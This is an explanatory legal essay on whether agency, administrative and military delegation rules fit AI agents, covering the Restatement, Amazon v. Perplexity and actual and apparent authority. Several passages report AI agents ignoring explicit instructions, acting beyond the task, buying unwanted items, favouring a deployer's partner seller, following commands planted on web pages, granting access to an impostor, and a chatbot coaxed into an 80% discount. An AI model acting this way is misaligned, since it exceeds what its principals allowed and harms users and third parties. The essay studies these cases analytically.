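# Delegated Authority and AI Agents: Agency Law, Administrative Law and Rules of Engagement

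## What is delegated authority, and what changes when the delegate is an AI agent?

Delegated authority is power that one person gives another, usually with limits. A homeowner lets a broker negotiate the sale of a house, a minister leaves licensing decisions to officials, and a general lets a pilot decide whether to fire on certain kinds of target. Lawyers have had rules for such arrangements for centuries, written for people and for organisations run by people. In the past few years, people have begun to hand similar tasks to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan and take actions for someone with limited supervision.

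The basic terms come from private law. A *principal* is the person or body for whom an agent acts. A *legal agent* is a person who has agreed to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A *third party* is anyone outside that relationship who deals with or is harmed by the agent. The agreement can be informal or implied (Kleinberger, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, 2011), so the relationship can arise without any document. The standard American definition is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law on which US courts often rely. Under that definition, the relationship is also *fiduciary*, meaning the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.

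Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that changes the state of its environment according to an objective. That definition does not require consent or loyalty, and the phrase "AI agent" does not imply any legal status.

### Ability, permission and power

It is easy to confuse what a delegate can do, what she may do, and what legal effect her act will have. *Legal Power* (Reidhav and Lindahl, 2017) distinguishes legal power from both permissibility and the practical ability to bring about a legal effect.

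Suppose the owner of a bakery gives a buyer, Ana, the login for a flour supplier's website and tells her to spend no more than $500. Ana is able to order any amount with the login, but she has permission to spend only $500. That limit does not settle whether she has the legal power to bind the bakery to a $2,000 order. If the owner had earlier told the supplier that Ana handles all the bakery's orders, the supplier could probably hold the bakery to the full price, and the owner would have to recover the excess from Ana.

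An agent can also have permission without the power to bind the principal. Some statutes require a principal to authorise certain transactions, commonly sales of land, in a signed document. An agent with only a spoken instruction to sell has the owner's permission and can sign a contract, but under the Restatement the signature ordinarily does not bind the owner unless the owner's own conduct led the buyer to rely on it. In everyday speech, "authority" covers the permission, the power and sometimes the instruction that created them, so "she had no authority to do that" is ambiguous.

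Engineers tend to use "delegation" to mean granting access. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may reach, starts from the meaning in contract law, the transfer of duties from one party to another. It then defines delegation so that access-control software can enforce it, on the ground that limiting access to resources is easier than constraining everything an agent might do. Such a delegation can lapse at a set time, apply only in one region, or require approval from several people. The worked example in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) is a digital credential with which a user, Alice, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. Government guidance can blur the terms too. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative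 names for the range of actions open to an agent.

This is reasonable for a software designer, because a well-built permission makes it impossible to do what it forbids. But it doesn't settle the question of legal power. If a faulty check lets through a $60,000 trade, the credential shows that Alice never permitted it. Whether she must honour the trade depends on other facts, including what she led the other side to believe.

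### Three bodies of law

Private agency law developed because merchants and landowners could not handle every transaction in person. Its central question is whether the agent's actions bind the principal. When a legal agent acts within her authority, the principal gets the benefits of the deal and bears its consequences, even if the agent used poor judgment. The agent owes the principal a duty to stay within her authority and follow lawful instructions. The law also protects third parties, because a supplier usually cannot see a purchasing agent's private instructions. A related rule makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not anyone made a contract.

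Administrative law deals with public power, and the question there is whether the person who made a decision was allowed to make it. Legislatures give powers to particular ministers, agencies and officers. A sheriff with a court's writ can sell a debtor's property, but an identical auction held by a neighbour would not transfer ownership. If the wrong official decides, or the right one goes further than the statute permits, a court can set the decision aside as *ultra vires*, beyond the decision-maker's legal powers. The appearance of authority counts for much less than it does in commerce, because officials cannot expand their statutory powers by acting as though they had more.

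*Rules of engagement* are military orders that state when, where, against whom and on whose approval force is allowed. A commander may keep the decision on some targets for herself and delegate others to a pilot or a platoon leader. The rules can be stricter than the law of armed conflict but can never permit what it forbids. A court cannot undo a strike the way it can unwind a contract or quash a licence, so military law relies on approval beforehand and on discipline or prosecution afterwards.

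### From an instruction to an action

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding other software, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sorts into planning, memory and tool use. If a user asks an agent to arrange a holiday abroad, the model first breaks the goal into smaller tasks, such as choosing a destination, booking flights and getting a visa. It draws on stored information about the user's budget and tastes. It then issues commands to outside programs to search a travel site, fill in a form or make a payment with the user's credentials. The result of each command goes back to the model, which produces the next step.

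*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only systems that operate with little oversight, pursue high-level goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls by themselves), change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. It lists 30 widely used products that met these and other criteria at the end of 2025. It also warns that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation when applied to software.

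Users differ in how much they leave to the agent. IMDA describes four arrangements. In the first, a person approves every step. In the second, the agent works alongside a person and stops at significant steps. In the third, the agent works alone and asks only at critical steps, such as deleting a database. In the fourth, a person only observes and may audit the work afterwards.

Even close supervision leaves gaps for the agent to fill, because people give instructions in ordinary language. Kolt discusses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in which an agent is told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which websites the agent may use, when it should come back for approval, or whether it may engage other agents. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI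 Agents* that anyone who gives such an instruction delegates discretion along with the task. Human agents also receive vague instructions, and agency law has long allowed them the latitude they reasonably understand the task to require.

### Developer, deployer, user and third party

The standard case in agency law involves two people and an outsider, but more parties stand behind an AI agent. The *developer* is the company that builds the system, the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to work, and the *user* is the person who instructs it. One party may hold more than one of these roles, and a role may be split among several parties. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, distinguish the company that trains the underlying model from the one that hosts it and the one that writes the surrounding software. This split is common. Staufer and colleagues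 found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied ran on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

The chain alone is not enough to identify the principal. Riedl and Desai mention two real incidents in which software went beyond what anyone wanted. In one, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user was the natural candidate for principal, and the shop was the third party. In the other, an airline's chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The passenger typed the questions, but the chatbot was doing the airline's work, so the airline, as deployer, looks like the principal and the passenger like the third party.

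A deployer that stands between user and shop can also have its own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the deployer has an arrangement with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, yet a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The third party may also not know that it is dealing with an AI, since most of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied did not disclose this by default.

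### What the rules assume about a delegate

The three bodies of law developed around delegates who are legal persons, agree to act, understand their instructions, own property and have reason to fear punishment. An AI agent partly understands its instructions but has none of the other characteristics.

*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Companies have it, so a delegate need not be human. But the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, and its commentary treats computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools through which a person acts. Scholars dispute whether that should remain the rule.

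*Consent* matters because a legal agent takes on duties by agreeing to act, and she can resign by telling the principal. An AI agent runs because somebody starts it. It may output "I'll take care of it", and its training may lead it to refuse certain requests, but neither response means that anyone has accepted a legal duty.

*Understanding* is the hard case. A legal agent's actual authority depends on what she reasonably believes the principal wants. Riedl and Desai give the example of an assistant who must send a document overnight, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. She may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has had recent delays. An AI agent can often make the same kind of inference, whether or not software has beliefs. It can also get things wrong. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents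 had handled delegated work, and found 6,623 failures. In 13.0% of them an agent had ignored an explicit instruction, in 7.5% it had acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it had taken a consequential step without asking. These percentages are shares of reported failures, not error rates per task. Failures to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31.4% of the total in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026, which Mittal and colleagues think may reflect better models.

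Even an AI agent that interprets instructions well may not know who gave them. A model processes the user's request and the text of a web page in much the same way, so a stranger can plant commands on a page the agent will read. Cheong and colleagues describe a case in which someone obtained administrator access from an AI agent just by copying its owner's display name. Impostors can fool human assistants too, but a human assistant would rarely follow commands she found on a shop's website.

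*Assets* give an injured principal something to claim. If the assistant in the courier example spends $150 when she was authorized to spend only $100, she owes the principal the extra $50. An AI agent may have access to a bank account, but the money in it belongs to someone else.

Human delegates stay within bounds in large part because they fear punishment. An agent who oversteps can lose her reputation and future income, an official can lose her post, and a soldier can go to prison. Cheong and colleagues observe that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability cannot deter them. Kolt likewise doubts that financial rewards and penalties would change how an AI agent pursues a goal. As a precaution, a developer can train a model to avoid certain conduct. This may work well, but it does not compensate anyone the model still harms.

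*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation to include transferring responsibility and accountability as well as authority, whether the delegate is a human or an AI. Ana can take on responsibility in the ordinary sense because the bakery can dismiss or sue her, but it is harder to see how an AI agent could. If the bakery replaces her with an agent that orders $2,000 of flour, the supplier may still have a claim against the bakery, but the bakery has no claim against the software. It must bear the loss or try to recover it from the deployer or the developer.

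Official guidance so far mostly tells organisations to settle such matters in advance. Singapore's framework calls for a clear allocation of responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). This helps a company decide who should watch the agent. But a supplier with an unpaid invoice, or a bakery with too much flour, needs to know when an AI agent's act legally binds its principal and who is liable when the agent goes beyond its instructions.

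## Is an AI agent an agent in law or a tool?

In the orthodox American view, if the bakery replaces Ana with software, the software is a tool rather than an agent, and any order placed through it is the bakery's own. That view comes from the American Law Institute's definition of agency and its comment on computer programs. Scholars were debating the point long before language models could make purchases, and in 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who is acting when an AI agent takes an action.

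### The definition, element by element

Section 1.01 of the Restatement, which Kolt treats as the most authoritative text on the subject, says that agency requires one person to manifest assent that another person will act on her behalf and under her control. The other person must consent, and the resulting relationship is fiduciary. Under section 1.02, what people call the arrangement is not controlling, even if the label is common usage in an industry.

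The principal's assent is easy to establish, because a person can *manifest* it by words or conduct. The bakery's owner does so by typing "keep us in flour, up to $500 a week".

Consent is harder to establish. Courts infer it from outward behaviour, so someone who starts a job at another's request has usually agreed to do it. An AI agent can behave the same way, but a person's behaviour is evidence that they have taken on an obligation. A vending machine also does what the customer wants when it receives a coin, and nobody infers a promise from that. To infer consent from an AI agent's conduct, a court would first have to accept that software can have obligations.

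Agency law requires that the principal be able to give instructions along the way and end the relationship, although she need not watch every step. Software meets this control requirement better than most people do, because the owner can stop an AI agent in the middle of a task, change its spending limit or delete it. But the trainer, the host and the developer also control the agent, through the model's weights, system instructions and further prompts. Cheong and colleagues point out in *Agents Aren't Agents* that when a developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the developer's prevail for reasons of safety and security.

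As a fiduciary, a legal agent may not take secret commissions or misuse confidential information, and must act with reasonable care and pass on facts the principal needs. A developer can train a model to behave this way, and it may do so more reliably than some people. But a court can order a human agent to hand over a bribe, and it cannot order a program to do so.

An AI agent can do much of what the definition describes, but it is not a legal person, as the definition requires. The Restatement's list of persons covers individuals, organisations, governments and any other entity with the capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A legislature could put software in that last category. Wyoming already lets a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body run partly by computer code, register as a limited liability company. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions this as a sign that personhood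 for AI may eventually be possible. However, the legal person in Wyoming is the company, and the code is only part of how it operates.

### Programs, dogs and instrumentalities

A comment to section 1.04 deals directly with computers. The Institute reasoned that animals and inanimate objects cannot be principals or agents, because only a holder of rights and duties can be either. Its example is a dog trained to fetch beer. The dog acts at its owner's command and for her benefit, and it may seem willing, but it is not her agent. If it came back with the neighbour's beer, the neighbour might well have a claim against the owner, but the claim would be based on how she kept or handled the dog.

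The comment puts programs in the same class. They are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in a way that neither the designer nor the user anticipated. The user faces the same legal consequences as she would if any other instrument failed. The point about unanticipated malfunctions matters most for AI agents, because their errors are often unanticipated.

The comment has limited authority. A Restatement can persuade courts but does not bind them as a statute would. The Institute also wrote that programs are instrumentalities "at present", which leaves room for a different answer later. And the comment dates from 2006, when most commercial programs applied rules that people had written in advance.

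### The argument for agent status

If an AI agent is treated as a tool, whoever uses it is always responsible for what it does. A company cannot escape a bad bargain by blaming its software, and a supplier need not find out how much freedom the buyer's program had. The weakness of this view is that AI agents make choices, which ordinary tools do not. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. The user may learn the name of the hotel only after the agent has paid for it. Calling that booking the user's own act is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one.

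Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case against that fiction in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They objected that the tool view binds users to every contract a program makes, even contracts that no user would have approved and no careful user could have foreseen. Agency law uses the concept of authority to decide which contracts bind a principal. Chopra and White would apply that concept to software, giving a program authority to make the kinds of contract its user had set it up to make. They would also carry over the rule that an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's, so a company could not plead ignorance of facts that its systems held but no employee had read.

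They answered the problem of personality by arguing that an agent can have the power to bind someone else without having the capacity to be bound itself. Roman slaves made contracts for their masters although Roman law gave them almost no standing of their own. Modern law lets a minor act as an agent even though she could get out of many contracts she made for herself.

The comparison with slaves and minors helps only partly, because both understand what a promise is, and a minor has rights and can own property. A human agent who claims authority she lacks is also generally liable to the third party for the resulting loss. If a program's user could avoid an order by saying the program had no authority to place it, the supplier would have no agent to recover the loss from.

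Lawrence Solum considered this difficulty in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which Kolt calls the seminal article in the field. Solum imagined an AI gradually taking over a trustee's work. At first it advises a human trustee, then the human only approves its recommendations, and finally the person setting up the trust asks why the human is needed. One objection was that an AI could not compensate anyone for a breach, but Solum replied that insurance might. Another was that it would lack the judgment to handle unforeseen situations. Models have improved enough since 1992 to weaken the objection about judgment. Insurance could pay for losses, but it would not give an AI a reason to fear being sued.

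In *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), Anthony Bellia took up the narrower question of when a bargain that a program makes without human review should bind the person using the program. He looked to agency principles for help in answering it. By then, legislatures were answering much of the question with statutes that attribute a program's acts to its user.

### Agency law without agent status

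More recent writers have mostly moved from asking whether software qualifies as an agent to asking what use agency law has if software does not qualify.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, begins with legal rules that depend on a person's state of mind. In US law, for instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If software has no intentions, a company could reduce its liability by giving an employee's work to a program. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by holding the people who design and deploy AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower the standard of care. Their title uses "agent" to mean a source of risk that people set in motion, and their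 argument does not depend on whether software can consent.

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to diagnose what can go wrong. An agent usually has information that the principal lacks. It also has discretion, its loyalty is uncertain, and it may pass work on to others. These problems also arise with software. Kolt doubts the effectiveness of monitoring and enforcement, as well as rewards and penalties, because AI agents make many decisions very quickly and people cannot interpret them. The bakery's owner could question Ana about an odd order and read her emails. But a program might place a thousand orders before anyone looked, and its explanation might not reflect how it had chosen them. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and to assign liability.

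Desai and Riedl agree about the problems but are more hopeful about engineering. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", which programmers can meet partly by restricting what an agent can access. They reject calls to treat software agents as human ones, since AI agents are "fundamentally software", and they suspect that such talk helps people who want to claim that software is conscious. The clearest omission they find in current practice is loyalty. Computer scientists have worked on making models safe and obedient but have no counterpart to agency law's rules on conflicts of interest. This is a sensible use of the doctrine, though a specification helps users only if their supplier chooses to follow it or a court can make the supplier do so.

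*Agents Aren't Agents* makes the more basic objection that it is often unclear who would be the principal and who the agent. A traveller who books through an airline's own AI agent is at best a third party, like the passenger who was promised a lower fare. Cheong and colleagues also invent a literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. The author's legal agent is LitAI. The software could not even be a subagent, a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. They argue that the only workable arrangement is for the company to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

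They also argue that an AI agent would be unfit for the role even if a legislature made it a legal person, because it takes rules from too many parties to be loyal to any one of them. That seems too strong, since a lawyer must refuse to forge a document for a client and is still the client's agent. Safety rules that stop a model from helping with fraud look much the same. The argument is stronger for commercial instructions, such as a hidden preference for sellers who pay the provider, which a human agent could not follow without the principal's informed consent.

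### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon (2025) gave its account of the dispute in a letter of 31 October 2025. It had noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August and alleged that Perplexity had concealed the agent by identifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon asked that the agent operate openly, as its conditions of use required. Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical barrier that kept the Assistant out only briefly. Amazon sued in November and compared Perplexity to "any other intruder" in its complaint, which is quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

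The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law with criminal and civil penalties, and on a similar California statute. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Amazon could cite in support Facebook's case against Power Ventures, in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2016 that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have willingly given that party their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had yet applied that reasoning to AI agents.

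Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court found the question close but thought Amazon likely to win. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's systems, or using accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold, so the ban never took effect.

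On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) details the court's reasoning, which began with how the system works. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser, never Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon's servers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon pages the browser fetches and sends them to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions. The servers send back the next operation, which the Assistant carries out in the browser.

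Amazon argued that Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant's every step. The judges disagreed; in their view, the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. They also reasoned that the Assistant could not be the one gaining access, because the Act applies to "whoever" does so and that word refers to persons. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing that, however advanced the Assistant might be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". To interpret "whoever", the court cited a dictionary and a definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code that covers individuals, companies and other associations.

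The rule that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour also supported the result. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They also thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology. The California claim failed because that state's statute, like the federal one, applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

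The court sided with Perplexity because it concluded that the Assistant was a tool and that the user, rather than Perplexity, was using it. The second conclusion was essential because companies also act through tools, so the court could have called the Assistant a tool and still found that Perplexity was using it to enter Amazon's store. That conclusion depended heavily on where the software ran. An agent that does the same shopping from a browser in its developer's data centre would contact Amazon from the developer's machines, and a court might well decide that case differently. Wilson Sonsini accordingly advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. No court has yet defined how much a provider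 must do before it becomes the one who acts.

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. The ruling concerns "access" under one statute, on a preliminary record, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. The ruling contains no general test for attributing an AI agent's acts, as the law firm Shumaker also points out, and the court did not consider whether the Assistant met the Restatement's definition of an agent.

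Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the panel had failed to defer to the district court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If Amazon proves that allegation, the question could reopen, because the August ruling rested heavily on the facts about the system. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, also reports that Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised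 AI agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

### What turns on the label

Suppose again that the bakery receives the $2,000 bill for flour. If Ana placed the order, the owner can argue that she exceeded her authority, although what the owner told the supplier may defeat the argument. If a program placed the order and the law regards the program as a tool, the order is the owner's own, much as if the owner had typed an extra zero. The owner cannot argue that the program exceeded its authority, because a tool has none. The owner has only the defences that contract law gives to anyone who makes a mistake, such as that the supplier must have noticed the error.

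For routine purchases, it seems fair that the owner bears the loss. The owner chose the software, set its limit and could have required approval for large orders, while the supplier saw only an order. This is less fair where the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong, for example because a small bakery had ordered forty tonnes. Agency law would not let that supplier rely on apparent authority. A court that follows the tool view has to use the law of mistake or fraud to reach the same result.

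Classing an AI agent as a tool can work in the user's favour when someone is injured. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. The owner of a tool is usually liable only for her own carelessness, unless a stricter rule applies to the activity.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the label protected the developer but may leave its customers open to claims. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, she may be breaking its conditions of use by sending the Assistant there. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against users, and the court did not rule out such claims.

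Even if the software is a tool, the company behind it can still be the user's agent. In the LitAI example, the company is the author's legal agent. It owes her loyalty, has assets, and cannot excuse a disastrous pitch by saying that the software wrote it. But her rights against the company may be weaker than they appear, because the parties can modify an agent's duties by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, require arbitration and bar class actions.

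## How would actual and apparent authority apply to an AI agent?

A firm furnishing a new office tells its AI agent to buy at most 100 chairs and pay at most $200 each. The agent orders 150 chairs at $190 each, for a total of $28,500, including $9,500 for the 50 chairs over the limit. If the agent is a tool, the order is the firm's own and the firm's private limit makes no difference. But suppose a court treated the agent like a human buyer and asked whether it had authority to place the order.

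*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that principals who want to escape a contract typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded her authority. The firm would make the second argument. The supplier could rely on actual authority, apparent authority, estoppel or ratification, each of which can make a principal liable on an agent's contract, according to Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025). Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* notes that US courts have not squarely decided how these doctrines apply to AI agents, so both sides would have to argue from cases about people.

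### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, at the time she acts, that the principal wants her to act that way. Her belief must come from the principal's own words or conduct. Authority is *express* if the principal names the act, and *implied* if the act is necessary or incidental to what he asked for. A driver told to take a package across the country can buy petrol on her employer's account, even if he never mentioned petrol.

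Riedl and Desai compare actual authority to a software specification, but agency law allows for gaps in the specification. In Desai and Riedl's version of the courier example, the employer tells his assistant that the document is urgent but sets no price limit, and he picks up the phone before she can ask questions. She chooses FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. She probably had implied authority, because she could reasonably think that speed mattered more than cost. If she paid with her own money, he must reimburse her. An AI agent would have paid with the employer's card, so the only question would be whether anyone had to reimburse him.

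An act that serves the principal's goal can still fall outside the agent's actual authority if no reasonable person would think the principal wanted it. In an Open Casebook example, an assistant sent to fetch a $5 cup of coffee charges a $12,000 espresso machine to her employer's account. Desai and Riedl cite a software equivalent from an OpenAI paper, in which an agent told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan.

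Vague instructions can give an agent a great deal of authority, perhaps more than the principal realises. In Kolt's example of the instruction to make $1 million, buying stock and paying for advertisements are probably incidental to the goal, but selling counterfeit handbags is not. It is harder to say whether the agent may spend its whole $100,000 budget on garden furniture. Under the Restatement's comments, an agent should infer reasonably what the principal wants, and Kolt notes that the agent must sometimes ask. But if the principal leaves a choice to the agent, and the choice was reasonable at the time, the principal cannot disown it just because it turned out badly. Kolt suggests training AI agents to treat their principals' goals as uncertain, so that they ask more often, though frequent questions would make delegation less useful.

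Implied authority also limits which terms an agent can accept. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which Open Casebook reprints, a son signed the papers when his elderly mother entered a nursing home. He had signed medical documents for her for years, always after discussing them with her. This time he did not, and one of the papers was an agreement to send disputes to arbitration instead of court. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required for admission, but not the arbitration agreement, which was optional.

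AI agents will meet the same problem at online checkouts. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) gives the example of a household shopping agent that buys a suitable replacement product on terms that turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. By the reasoning in *Koricic*, the agent would have implied authority to accept the terms that every buyer must accept, but not to accept an optional maintenance plan. The subscription is a closer case if the seller offers the product only that way, because a reasonable shopper might look for another seller or ask first.

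The chair order is an easier case because "at most 100" is an express limit, and an agent cannot use implied authority to override it. The price of $190 was within the agent's authority, but the quantity was not.

### Whose understanding counts?

A human agent has actual authority only if she believes that the principal wants the act and that belief is reasonable. Kolt points out that how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question and that deciding what it "believes" is controversial. Section 2.02 provides a test based on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have interpreted the instruction. A court might apply that test to a prompt to avoid deciding whether software has beliefs.

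This solution is incomplete because, under section 2.02, what the agent knew about the principal's meaning also matters. If the assistant knew that her employer always meant "by the cheapest service that will get there", she could not rely on a stranger's more generous reading. For software, the best substitute for this knowledge is probably the record of what the model had received. If the firm had said in an earlier message that it had room for only 100 chairs, a court could treat the agent as having notice of that limit, whether or not the model took it into account.

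The "agent's position" also needs defining. A buyer who has worked at the firm for five years knows its habits and can ask a colleague, whereas an AI agent may have only a prompt and a few connected files. The Restatement refers to circumstances of which the agent "has notice", which suggests judging an AI agent's reading of its instructions by the information it had. A firm that gives its agent very little context would then have to accept readings that its own staff would have known to be wrong.

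Most of an AI agent's general knowledge comes from its training. The agent can use this knowledge to interpret an instruction, but not as a substitute for one. In an example from Open Casebook, an assistant reads in a magazine that employers like hers usually want their assistants to fetch coffee, so she buys a coffee and has the seller bill her employer. She probably lacks actual authority, because her belief came from the magazine and not from her employer. An AI agent that orders extra chairs because companies in its training data often kept spares is in much the same position.

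Hidden instructions from a developer raise a similar objection. Suppose the developer had told the agent to round orders up whenever this lowered the unit price. The extra 50 chairs would then reflect the developer's wishes, and the firm could say it had never expressed any such wish. But if the firm had known about the setting and left it on, the agent could reasonably have taken that as approval.

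The firm's unexpressed intentions do not count either. If an employee meant to type 10 but typed 100, an agent with no reason to suspect a mistake would have authority to buy 100. Likewise, under section 3.10, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A human buyer has notice when she reads the email cancelling the order. For an AI agent, a court would have to choose between the moment the firm changed the setting and the moment the software next checked it. An agent that places orders every few seconds could place many between those two moments.

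### Apparent authority

Since the agent lacked actual authority to buy 150 chairs, the supplier would rely on apparent authority, which many Commonwealth courts call *ostensible authority*. This depends on the supplier's belief, not the agent's. Under sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the Restatement, the supplier must have reasonably believed that the agent had authority, and that belief must have come from something the principal said or did.

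Secret instructions therefore do not limit apparent authority. Singapore Law Watch explains that without this rule, suppliers would have to make inquiries before they could safely deal with an agent, and might need a formal resolution from a corporate buyer. Desai and Riedl add that principals could otherwise keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest.

The outcome of the chair case depends on what the supplier saw. Suppose the firm's office manager had written to the supplier, "Our AI purchasing agent handles all furniture orders." An order for 150 ordinary chairs would not seem strange from a firm of that size, so the firm would owe the full $28,500. If the manager had added that any order above 100 chairs needed her signature, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent could place this one alone.

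Now suppose the firm had told the supplier nothing, and the agent had messaged the supplier that it had authority to buy 150 chairs. A language model can easily produce such a statement, but the statement would not bind the firm. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, an apparent agency cannot arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. The instruction also requires the third party to have relied to its detriment on the principal's representation, which the Restatement's definition does not mention.

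Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the firm stops using the agent for furniture but doesn't tell the supplier, section 3.11 lets the supplier keep relying on the office manager's message as long as that is reasonable. Turning off the agent would prevent new orders, but just changing its instructions would not protect the firm if the agent ordered furniture anyway.

### Websites, brands, logins and disclaimers

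Third parties will usually have to infer an AI agent's authority from how the business presents it, because most businesses will not send a letter introducing the agent.

A seller's chatbot usually appears on the company's own website under its name. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that customers can reasonably rely on such a chatbot because the company has given it an official customer-service role and customers cannot see its instructions. That seems right for ordinary questions about prices and refunds. But a company that offers a chatbot to answer questions may not be telling the public that the chatbot can negotiate.

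Hinojosa discusses a dispute that a small British business described on Reddit in February 2026. A customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer larger and larger discounts, until it offered 80% off and generated a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and entered the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. A court would probably have found it unreasonable for the customer to believe the chatbot had authority to offer the discount, given its size, the hour of persuasion and the fact that the checkout rejected the code before the customer paid.

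A business will find it harder to disown a chatbot's offer when the offer is modest. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the price was too good. A business can generally withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted, whether an employee or a chatbot made it. But once a customer has accepted, regretting the price is not a sufficient reason for the business to deny that the chatbot had authority.

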